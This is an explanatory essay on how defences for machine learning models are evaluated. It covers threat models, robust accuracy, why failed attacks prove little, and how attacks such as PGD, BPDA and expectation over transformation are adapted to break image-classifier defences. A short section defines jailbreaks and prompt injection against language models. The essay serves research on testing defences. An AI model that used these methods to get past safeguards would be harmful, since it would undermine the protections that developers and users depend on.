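# What attacks that defeat a machine learning defence can and cannot show about its limits

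## What is being attacked, and what is a defence supposed to guarantee?

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. This makes it useful for jobs nobody can write rules for, such as recognising faces or answering questions in plain English, but also exposes it to attacks that ordinary software does not face. Some attackers corrupt the examples a model learns from. Others query a finished model to find out whose data it was trained on, or give it an input designed to make it go wrong. A *defence* is a change to a model, its training or its surroundings that its designers intend to stop a stated kind of attack. Researchers mostly test a defence by trying to defeat it, and what the result shows depends on what the designers promised.

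An image classifier takes a picture, which a computer stores as a long list of numbers, and returns a label. In the field's standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised or lowered each number in a photograph of a panda by 0.007. That is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and no viewer would notice it. According to OpenAI's description of the demonstration, GoogLeNet, a neural network for labelling photographs, classified the altered image as a gibbon with high confidence.

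The attack must choose which numbers in the picture to raise and which to lower. Training a network involves calculating how its error would change if each internal weight moved a little, and the same calculation works for the pixels. It gives the direction that increases the error for each number, and the attack changes all the numbers at once, each by one small step in that direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for why such a small step can be enough, using a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of *n* inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so a step of 0.007 moves the total by about a thousand times *m*. Random noise of the same size does almost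 nothing, because the changes mostly cancel. Deep networks are more complicated, and it is still an open question whether they are close enough to linear for this to be the main explanation. Another suggestion is that classifiers rely on features of images that mean nothing to people.

Other networks have the same weakness as GoogLeNet. A year earlier, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had shown that a hardly perceptible change could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. An attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

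### Why test the worst case at all

Classifiers still label most panda images correctly, so it is fair to ask why adversarial examples matter. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give three reasons in their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and which one applies affects how a defence should be tested.

The obvious reason to study attacks is that real attackers exist. People who send spam or write malware gain directly when a filter misses their work. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, report that the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. They also describe a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among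 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without calculating anything, unlike the attacker in the panda experiment.

A second reason to test against an adversary is to find rare failures that could happen by chance. Suppose a system fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, so they can hardly distinguish this system from a perfect one. A capable adversary who searches for the failure might find it. If that adversary searches hard and finds nothing, Carlini and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the failure won't happen by chance either.

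Classifiers match or beat people on some standard image tests, yet small perturbations can reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing, which suggests that they reach their answers differently from people. But the experiments in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) indicate that some adversarial images also mislead people who see them only briefly.

### Threat models and the perturbation limit

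No defence can be guaranteed to stop every attack. An attacker who may change every pixel without limit can replace a picture of a panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and the classifier would be right to label it a gibbon. So a defence comes with a *threat model*, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and the defence is claimed to work only under those conditions. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because, without one, either no experiment could contradict the claim or any experiment could. They take this argument from the philosophy of science.

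An attacker may want only a particular kind of mistake. The maker of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless and may not care about harmless ones flagged as malicious. Attackers' capabilities also vary. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters, provided the altered program still does its damage. For images, researchers usually require the altered picture to lie within a distance ε, the *perturbation limit*, of the original. The most common measure of distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value in the picture. Under this norm, a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm measures the straight-line distance between the two pictures, and ℓ0 counts how many values changed.

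Attackers who crop phishing pages don't keep their changes within an ℓ∞ limit. Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓ∞ threat model matches real threats poorly, but defend it as a minimum. A model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, while resisting tiny changes is much weaker evidence that it will resist realistic ones.

The limit does allow an exact definition of what a defence should achieve. The worst-case loss is

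$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\;\max_{x'\,:\,D(x,x')\,\le\,\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an ordinary input and *y* its correct label, a pair drawn from 𝒳, the kind of data the model is built for. The altered input *x′* must lie within distance ε of *x*, as measured by *D*. The model's output on it is *f*(*x′*), and the loss *L* is a number that grows as that output gets further from the right answer. The "max" takes the highest loss that any allowed alteration of *x* can cause, and 𝔼 averages this over inputs. Ordinary training uses nearly the same formula without the "max".

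Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that this expression describes both attack and defence. Attacking a model means solving the inner maximum, and training a robust model means choosing weights that make the whole expression small. An ideal defence would bring it close to zero, which would guarantee that no attack within the limit works, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But for networks of any useful size, nobody can usually compute the maximum exactly. An attack is a search for it, and if the search stops short, the model looks safer than it is.

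### Two ways of keeping score

Loss values are hard to interpret, so papers report *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the threat model. An input should count only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed alteration. Nobody can try them all, so published figures normally measure accuracy against the attacks someone ran. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, against the strongest attacks they tried.

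The *attack success rate* measures the same contest from the attacker's side, as the share of attempts, or of target tasks, on which an attack achieves its goal. The rate depends on which cases are counted. If a model labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 60 of those 90, its robust accuracy is 30%. The attack success rate is 67% if we count only the pictures the model originally labelled correctly, and 70% if we count all 100 and treat the ten original errors as successes.

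The measured success rate also depends on how the results of several attacks are combined. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on half of the pictures, but on opposite halves. Reporting only the better attack gives a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both can fool the model on every picture. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend trying every attack on each input and counting the input as safe only if all of them fail.

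### What the attacker knows, and what the defender may hide

Under *white-box* access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. Under *black-box* access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which may include the model's confidence in each label or only the predicted label, and the number of queries may be limited. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between *gray-box*. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a defence that holds against every white-box attacker also holds against every black-box one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

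Black-box attackers are weaker, but often not by much. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its workings, and use the resulting adversarial examples on the real target. This often works because, as Szegedy and colleagues noticed, examples that fool one model often fool others. Mądry and colleagues reported 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against transferred attacks, compared with 46% against attacks with full knowledge of the model, so hiding the weights helped but was no substitute for robustness.

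Cryptographers have long held that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. The second, as Petitcolas (2023) summarises it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that a system must not require secrecy and that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put it more briefly: "the enemy knows the system." Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and hold that even under a black-box threat model it is unreasonable to assume that the method of defence will stay hidden.

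A defence may still keep some secrets, and two tests have been proposed for which ones. A secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. A defence that draws fresh random numbers for each input passes, as long as the attacker is allowed to know the distribution they come from. A defence that adds one fixed secret vector to the network's output fails the second test, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. A trained network's weights do badly on the first test, because replacing them means training another network. This is one good argument for assuming white-box access even when the weights sit on a company's server.

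### Language models: no natural limit

Two newer attacks target language models, the systems behind chatbots. In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user, who gives the model an input that makes it produce what its developer forbids. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is usually the user, whose intent the model then acts against.

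Neither jailbreaks nor prompt injection comes with a limit like ε, which bounds how far an attacker may alter an image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that research on attacking and defending language models is not making progress, trace the difference for jailbreaks to what the defender wants to protect. With images, the right answer depends on the input. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog proves nothing, so the rules have to keep the altered picture close to the original. A developer who never wants a model to give out bomb-making instructions wants that whatever the user types, so there is no original to stay close to and the attacker can use any text of any length. Prompt injection is just as open, because whoever controls the web page can write anything on it. Researchers could impose an artificial limit, for example by allowing the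 attacker only a prefix of fixed length, but Rando and colleagues note that the field has largely chosen to work on the realistic problem instead.

Success is also harder to score. A wrong label is easy to identify, but "harmful" has no formal definition. A model may repeat a nasty passage that the user has just pasted in, for example, without revealing anything new. Researchers often use a *judge model*, another language model that decides whether the attack has succeeded, but judges also make mistakes. Prompt injections are easier to score when the attacker wants a definite action, such as sending an email, because researchers can check whether the assistant did it.

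### Adaptive and non-adaptive attacks

A threat model specifies what an attacker may do, but not how hard the testers tried to break the defence. An *adaptive attack* is designed after the defence is fixed, with knowledge of how it works, and is limited only by the threat model. A *non-adaptive attack* is not designed against the defence being tested. It might be a well-known algorithm run with its default settings, or a list of jailbreaks collected before the defence existed. Whether an attack is adaptive does not depend on how much access the attacker has. A tester with access to every weight may still run a standard attack that ignores the defence, and someone who can only send queries may tailor each one to it.

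Carlini and colleagues regard surviving non-adaptive attacks as necessary but far from sufficient for showing that a defence is robust. Existing attacks were tuned on existing models, so a new defence can make them fail by accident, even though all the harmful inputs still exist and an adjusted search could find them. For image classifiers, much of that adjustment consists of writing a better loss function for the attack to maximise.

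Researchers now largely follow this advice, at least nominally. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that the share of published defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. It also found that authors commonly reused an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out what to change for their own, which makes the attack non-adaptive by the definition above.

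## What does a successful attack prove, and what does a failed one prove?

A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one, even if the same people ran both with the same care. Calling a classifier robust on a picture means claiming that it gives the right label for every alteration the threat model allows. One allowed alteration that gets a wrong label disproves the claim, and anyone who has the model can check this by feeding in the altered picture and measuring its distance from the original. A thousand alterations that get the right label leave all the others untested. A CIFAR-10 picture holds 3,072 numbers, and with a limit of 8/255 each number can take up to 17 values, which allows up to about 10^3780 versions of the picture.

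Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. A single attack can *break* a defence, but only if it disproves the designers' claim within their own threat model. Suppose the designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, and an attacker gets past the defence with changes that stay within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. On a CIFAR-10 picture, changing every value by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5, well beyond the 1.5 the designers claimed. Carlini and colleagues consider such a result worth publishing, since it suggests that the defence may have little practical use, but they don't count it as a break.

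Most papers claim a percentage, so refuting them means counting adversarial examples. A paper that reports 50% robust accuracy on 10,000 test pictures claims that the model classifies 5,000 of them correctly under every allowed alteration. Fooling the model on one of those 5,000 refutes the claim about that picture and lowers the figure by 0.01 percentage points. An attacker needs adversarial examples for 4,000 of them to bring the figure down to 10%. Each example remains valid as long as the model stays the same, so the figure can only fall as attacks improve.

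### Accuracy under attack is an upper bound

Give each input *x* a score *r*(*x*), which is 1 if the model labels it correctly under every allowed alteration and 0 otherwise. The true robust accuracy is the average of these scores. An attack *a* tries one allowed alteration of each input, *a*(*x*), and the tester records whether the model still returns the right label *y*. If *r*(*x*) is 1, the model must pass, because *a*(*x*) is one of the alterations it withstands. If *r*(*x*) is 0, the model fails only if the attack happens to find a harmful alteration. So the measured accuracy can never be lower than the true one:

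$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; r(x)\;\le\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x))=y\big]$$

The symbol **1**[...] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The inequality holds for any attack, even one that leaves every picture unchanged. For that attack, the right-hand side is the model's ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a paper reports 99% accuracy under attack and a later attack lowers the figure to 80%. Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to quote 80% from then on, and they call the original result wrong. Strictly, 99% is still a correct upper bound on the model's robustness. It was wrong as an estimate of that robustness, which is how most readers would have taken it.

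The gap between measured and true accuracy also varies between models. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe accuracy under the usual attacks as a substitute for worst-case accuracy, which researchers can't compute. A defence may improve the first without improving the second, and they call such a model obscured to the adversary. When they attacked several recent defences with gradient-free search methods, accuracy fell to near zero.

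Accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound on a defence's true accuracy, so it is a poor way to rank defences. Suppose one defence scores 60% under a standard attack and another scores 50%, but their true figures are 5% and 45%. Both upper bounds are correct, yet choosing the higher one selects the weaker defence. If journals and conferences prefer high scores, they will probably favour defences whose measured accuracy is far above their true accuracy, along with defences that work.

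### Combining several attacks

Running more attacks can tighten the upper bound on a model's accuracy under attack, provided the tester counts a picture as a failure if any of the attacks fools the model on it. For example, a model might label ten pictures correctly before any attack, then be fooled by attack A on pictures 1 to 3 and by attack B on pictures 4 to 6. Either attack alone gives an upper bound of 70%, while the two together give 40%.

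| Pictures | Label after attack A | Label after attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 4 to 6 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 7 to 10 | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Each attack alone gives a bound of 70%, and the two together give a tighter one of 40%. The tester gets it by taking the minimum over the set of attacks *A* for each input first, and the mean over inputs afterwards:

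$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\min_{a\in A}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x))=y\big]\;\le\;\min_{a\in A}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x))=y\big]$$

The model's accuracy here is 40% if the attacker can choose a separate attack for each picture, and 70% if the attacker must use the same attack on all of them. The first figure can never be higher than the second, because an attacker who can choose for each picture does at least as well as one who can't. With white-box access, choosing takes only computing time, since the attacker can try every attack in private first. Someone who gets a single try against a hidden model can't test attacks first and would do worse than the 40% suggests, but robust accuracy measures the model's worst case, regardless of how much luck an attacker would need to reach it.

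*New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes an addition to a software library of attacks, warns that a table of results for several attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is if it gives no combined figure. Four attacks that each fool the model on three pictures out of ten could between them fool it on all ten, yet the table would show 70% accuracy against each. Carlini and colleagues point out that separate figures also can't settle which of two defences is stronger when one does better against attack X and the other against attack Y, especially if one of the attacks is weak. They add that in practice the best single attack often comes very close to the combined figure, so combining the results may change little.

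Testing a defence with several attacks reveals more when the attacks differ in kind. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which counts a picture as safe only if all four fail. On some classifiers, some of the four failed dramatically, but at least one always worked well. Other models had similar accuracy under different attacks, even though the attacks succeeded on different pictures.

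AutoAttack is now commonly used to measure robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs it on 1,024 images. Croce and Hein fixed its settings in advance for every model, so it is a non-adaptive attack. Its result is a good upper bound on robustness, but an attack designed for the particular defence may still lower that bound.

### Random tests and what zero successes mean

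Random testing lets a tester attach a confidence level to the result without choosing specific attacks, but it often misses rare failures. A million random tests will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a billion tries, and a tester would need about three billion to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

A tester can also use a run of failed attempts to put an upper bound on an attack's success rate. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of 300 independent attempts all failing would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So after 300 such failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in *n* attempts puts the rate below about 3/*n* at the same confidence.

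That rate applies only to the process that produced the 300 attempts, and an attacker can use a different one. Consider the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain the panda. It has 150,528 inputs. Suppose all its weights are the same size, and the label flips once the weighted sum shifts by 5% of the largest shift the perturbation limit allows. An attacker who reads the signs of the weights can shift the sum by twenty times what is needed in a single step. A tester who moves each input up or down by coin toss has less than one chance in 10^81 of shifting it enough, by a standard inequality for sums of random numbers. The tester would see no successes in any number of trials that anyone could run. The 3/*n* bound would be correct, but only for perturbations chosen by coin toss.

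Random testing suits cases where the concern is accidental failure and the tests come from the conditions the system will meet in use. It is harder to justify for language models under attack. A list of 300 old jailbreaks is usually somebody's collection, not a random sample, so even a narrow statistical claim based on it is doubtful. Attempts are also not independent if one person made them all and adjusted each after seeing the result of the last.

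### How much a failed attack counts

A failed attack is some evidence that a defence works, and how much depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the defence was weak. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that few defences had withstood adaptive attacks, so suppose there is a 90% chance that a new defence is breakable. If an attack that would beat nine in ten breakable defences fails against it, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to about 47%. If the attack would beat only one in ten, its failure lowers the chance to about 89%. These numbers are made up, and in a real evaluation nobody knows in advance how strong an attack is against a new defence. Several failures in a row may not add much either, since similar attacks tend to fail for the same reason.

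A record without incidents is even weaker evidence of security if nobody was trying to attack. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, argues that a system may look secure because nobody has an incentive to attack it, and that the number of known flaws in a program may reflect its importance more than its insecurity.

### Why nobody can observe security

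Computer security has the same asymmetry on a larger scale. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) points out that people can see a system fail but can't see that it never will. If a prediction of a bad event has no deadline, experience can confirm it but can't refute it. His example is the prediction that somebody will guess a six-character password. Herley reports that he has used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because the account may be broken into next year.

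Herley argues that nobody can refute the claim that a precaution is *necessary*. Doing so would require finding a system that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. The claim that a precaution is *sufficient* can be refuted by one successful attack on a system that has it. New attacks can therefore always justify adding a precaution, but no observation can justify dropping one, so precautions accumulate. For example, people are commonly advised to use a different password for every account. Herley cites a calculation that someone who did this for 100 accounts, with passwords of 40 random bits each, would have to remember 4,525 bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

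Only part of this carries over to machine learning, because Herley's argument relies on security having to last into an open-ended future. A claim about a fixed classifier, a fixed picture and a stated limit on changes to the picture doesn't involve the future. There are finitely many allowed versions of the picture, and the classifier either mislabels one of them or doesn't. Nobody can check 10^3780 versions one at a time, but for some networks a mathematical proof, called a *certified bound*, can cover them all at once. Such a proof can refute some claims of necessity. For example, a certified classifier trained without adversarial examples would disprove the claim that no classifier can be robust unless it trains on them, at least for the pictures the proof covers.

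Herley's problem also applies to whether the threat model describes real attackers. If designers wrongly assume that attackers can't get the model's weights, a successful attack may reveal the mistake. But if they wrongly assume that attackers can get the weights, no observation will ever reveal it, and they may go on paying for protection that nobody needed. This is an argument against assuming white-box access for every deployed system, though not a very strong one, since companies do lose secrets and some publish their weights on purpose.

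### Is refutation the right standard?

Herley and van Oorschot (2017) took Herley's argument further in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, which reviews the philosophy of science and concludes that security researchers neglect lessons that other sciences learned long ago. One is that researchers should look for evidence against their beliefs, because supporting evidence is never final. Their best example is again about passwords. In 1978 two researchers recommended that passwords include capitals, digits and special characters, assuming that users would then choose random-looking strings. Organisations enforced the rule for three decades while hardly anyone checked the assumption. When researchers eventually measured the rule's effect, they found that it did not work as predicted.

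Herley and van Oorschot also criticise attackers. An attack shows that something is possible, but attack papers often don't say which belief the attack tests. We learn much more from breaking a system that experts thought secure than from breaking one that everybody already thought weak. By this standard, the first break of a new kind of image defence is more informative than the tenth break of the same kind.

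Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, reply that refutation is too narrow a standard. In their view it comes from a philosophy of science that later scholars have largely abandoned, in which scientists test logical statements against observations. They object to the idea that refuting evidence is always definitive. It is definitive only if the claim is a logical sentence with an exact meaning, and they argue that useful statements in biology and sociology are rarely like that. They would rather have researchers make structured observations, including case studies as well as experiments, and look for mechanisms that explain how a system produces its behaviour. They also complain that Popper, the philosopher who made refutation central, said nothing about how to design a reliable observation.

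The objection is weak against a claim that a classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 on a given set of pictures, because that claim is exact and a wrong label on any allowed picture contradicts it. Even so, the attacker must have tested the right system. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who re-examined a group of defences from a 2018 conference spent five times longer re-implementing them than attacking the re-implementations. If a re-implementation differs from the original in a way that matters, breaking it doesn't prove that the original can be broken. If a defence draws random numbers, the same picture may fool the model on one run and not on the next, so the claim has to be about how often the model is fooled.

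Spring and colleagues have a stronger case for jailbreaks, because there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. A single successful jailbreak may show only that the attacker and the developer disagree about which answers are harmful.

Spring and colleagues' point about mechanisms applies to both classifiers and language models. A designer who learns that a claim is false doesn't thereby learn why, or which other defences share the weakness. But the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Herley and van Oorschot admit that refutation has known problems as a definition of science, and Spring and colleagues endorse many of their practical recommendations, including that researchers state their claims explicitly.

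### Do researchers have to find failures to understand limits?

If failed attacks can't confirm a defence, researchers might be able to learn its limits only by making it fail. Böhme comes close to this view. He recommends building a defence, finding evidence against it, repairing both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and starting again. He compares security tools to fishing nets. Some fish will slip through any net, so it makes sense to keep improving the net by studying the fish that escape.

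Böhme's strongest example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. Researchers proved that it kept information confidential. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that an attacker could infer secrets from small differences in how long a processor took to run a program. The proof did not cover timing, so rechecking it would not have revealed the problem.

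But some limits can be known without running an attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5) can turn any picture into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. They use a similar argument for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so any claim of robustness to a median distance above 9 must be wrong. A certified bound, by contrast, establishes without an attack that a model does withstand changes up to a certain size.

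The same argument applies to the more common case of a large network with no proof of robustness, where the limit on changes to a picture is small enough that it still plainly shows the same thing. The network's true robust accuracy is then known only to lie between zero and the lowest accuracy measured under attack. Only a successful attack can lower that figure. Failed attacks leave it unchanged, though they may make people more confident that it is accurate.

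Even in this case a single failure reveals only one point beyond the limit. To find out where the limit lies, researchers can ask how small a change is enough, and measure the average distance to the nearest adversarial example:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\;\min_{x'\in A_{x,y}} D(x,x')\right]$$

Here *A* with subscripts *x*, *y* is the set of inputs that count as adversarial examples for *x*, such as those the model gives a label other than *y*. An attack that finds a harmful change of size 0.02 proves that the smallest harmful change is no larger than 0.02, though it may be much smaller. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack success rate against the size of the allowed change, and extending the plot until every attack succeeds. An operator can learn much more about when the defence fails from this curve than from a single success rate at 8/255. But the curve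 covers only the attacks that were tried, so a better attack may show that the defence fails at a smaller change.

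## How is an attack adapted to a particular defence?

Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. An attacker facing a new defence therefore has to find out why existing attacks fail on it and design one that works.

To attack a defended image classifier, the attacker usually reads the defence's paper and code, forms a hypothesis about why existing attacks fail, chooses a loss function and an optimiser to maximise it, runs the attack, then revises the hypothesis and tries again. Tramèr and colleagues did this for thirteen published defences and weakened all of them. They also recorded the ideas that failed, because earlier papers had mostly shown only the attack that worked, and they identified recurring themes. The main theme was simplicity. Their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried,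 because it is easier to see why a simple attack fails.

### The standard attack

Most attackers start from *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which searches for a harmful alteration in many small steps. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each step turns the current picture *x*ᵢ into the next one:

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{B}\Big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f(x_i),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here *L* is the loss and *y* is the right label. The gradient, ∇*L*, is the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the picture increases. The sign function turns each rate into +1 if raising the number increases the loss, −1 if lowering it does, and 0 if the rate is zero. The step size α is how far each number moves. *B* is the set of pictures within the perturbation limit, and Proj moves any number past the limit back to the nearest allowed value. The method is called "descent" because it was first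 described as descending on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing on the loss.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, the attack can change it by at most 8, and each step changes it by 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection puts it back to 108.

The attack on the panda was a single step of size ε. Taking several smaller steps usually works better because the attacker recalculates the gradient after each one. Attackers also often repeat the attack from several random starting points within the limit. Mądry and colleagues ran this kind of attack, called projected gradient descent (PGD), from 100,000 random starting points around individual test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would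 find much better alterations. The conjecture can only hold if the gradients are informative, and many defences make them uninformative.

### When the gradient is useless

*Gradient masking* occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but harmful inputs still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three causes in defences whose design inevitably masks gradients. Some defences contain a step, such as rounding, that has no gradient or a wrong one. Others make random choices, so the gradient changes from one computation to the next. A third group runs a network many times, feeding each output into the next run, and the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control on the way back through the runs.

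Designers can cause masking by accident. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that combined several networks, each trained to predict one digit of a code for the right label. Its paper reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, and nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5. No classifier can do better than guessing at the larger limit, so the second figure was a sign of masking. The implementation applied a chain of exponentials and logarithms that roughly cancelled out mathematically but caused large rounding errors when computed. Removing these operations and changing the loss brought accuracy at 0.031 below 20%. Targeting each wrong label in turn from several random starts brought it below 5%.

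### Replacing a component that has no gradient

As an example, suppose a defence rounds its input to one decimal place, and a classifier then answers "high" if the rounded value is above 0.55 and "low" otherwise. An input of 0.46 rounds to 0.5, so the answer is "low". The attacker wants the answer "high" and may move the input by up to 0.1. The attacker uses the rounded value as the loss, because the answer changes once that value exceeds 0.55.

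Rounding to one decimal place turns every input between 0.45 and 0.55 into 0.5, so the gradient at 0.46 is zero and PGD leaves the input unchanged even after a thousand steps. A tester who stopped there would wrongly record the defence as perfect.

The attacker can get around this by changing how the gradient is computed. Software first runs a forward pass, which computes the network's output layer by layer, and then a backward pass, which goes from the output to the input and multiplies the slopes of the layers. The attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding to one decimal changes a value by at most 0.05, so the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1, is a good substitute. With a step size of 0.05, the input now moves from 0.46 to 0.51 and then to 0.56, where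 the limit stops it. This rounds to 0.6, so the classifier outputs "high".

The rounding only removed the slope that an attack could follow to the answer "high". It didn't protect this input, because any input above 0.55 gets that answer with or without rounding. With rounding, an input of exactly 0.55 does too.

Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. If a defence puts a step *g* in front of a classifier *f*, and *g* changes its input only a little, the attacker estimates the gradient of the whole system at a picture *x̂* as

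$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker passes the picture through *g*, computes the gradient of the undefended classifier at the result, and uses that gradient to change the original picture. The same method works for a layer without a useful gradient anywhere in the network, if the attacker can find a smooth function that gives similar outputs. Athalye and colleagues did this for thermometer encoding, a defence that turns a value such as 0.66 into a row of ones and zeros, 1111110000. The identity function doesn't approximate this encoding well, so they replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual slope.

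Using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes would be simpler, but Athalye and colleagues found that this worked much less well or not at all. For instance, suppose the threshold in the rounding example is moved to 0.52. An attacker who has removed the rounding from both passes reaches 0.53, sees it cross the threshold and stops, but the real defence rounds 0.53 to 0.5 and still outputs "low". An attacker who keeps the rounding in the forward pass sees this failure and continues to 0.55 or beyond.

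BPDA gradients are slightly wrong, so attacks that use them often need more steps. BPDA also fails if no smooth function approximates the component it replaces. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues attacked runs PGD on each picture, and rejects the picture if changing its label takes too many steps or if its scores change too much under random noise. The defence's designers had tested it by applying BPDA to a sum of four losses, and the attack mostly failed. Tramèr and colleagues used an attack that didn't need the gradient of the step count. They made an adversarial example that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then searched along the straight line back to the original picture for a point that passed both checks. This cut accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, and the defence detected none of the altered pictures.

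### Averaging over randomness

A defence may also resize each picture by a random amount or switch off random parts of the network. The attacker can't predict these choices, and so looks for a change that works on average. The gradient of the average output is the average of the gradients, and the attacker can estimate it from *n* random draws *r*₁ to *r*ₙ:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x f_r(x)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_j}(x)$$

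*Expectation over transformation* (EOT) adapts an attack to a randomised defence by averaging the gradient over many of the defence's random draws. Suppose that raising a certain pixel increases the loss on 60% of the draws and lowers it by the same amount on the other 40%. An attacker who computes the gradient from one draw moves the pixel the wrong way 40% of the time. Averaging the gradients from 100 draws gives the wrong direction, or none, less than 3% of the time.

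Designers of random defences have tested them with adapted attacks that were too weak. One defence that Athalye and colleagues attacked resizes each picture to a random size and pads it with zeros in a random position. Its designers ran an attack against a small, fixed set of these patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy on pictures the model originally labelled correctly. They considered an attack on many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack was fitted too closely to its fixed set. When they drew new patterns during the attack, accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted a success only if the picture fooled the defence ten times out of ten.

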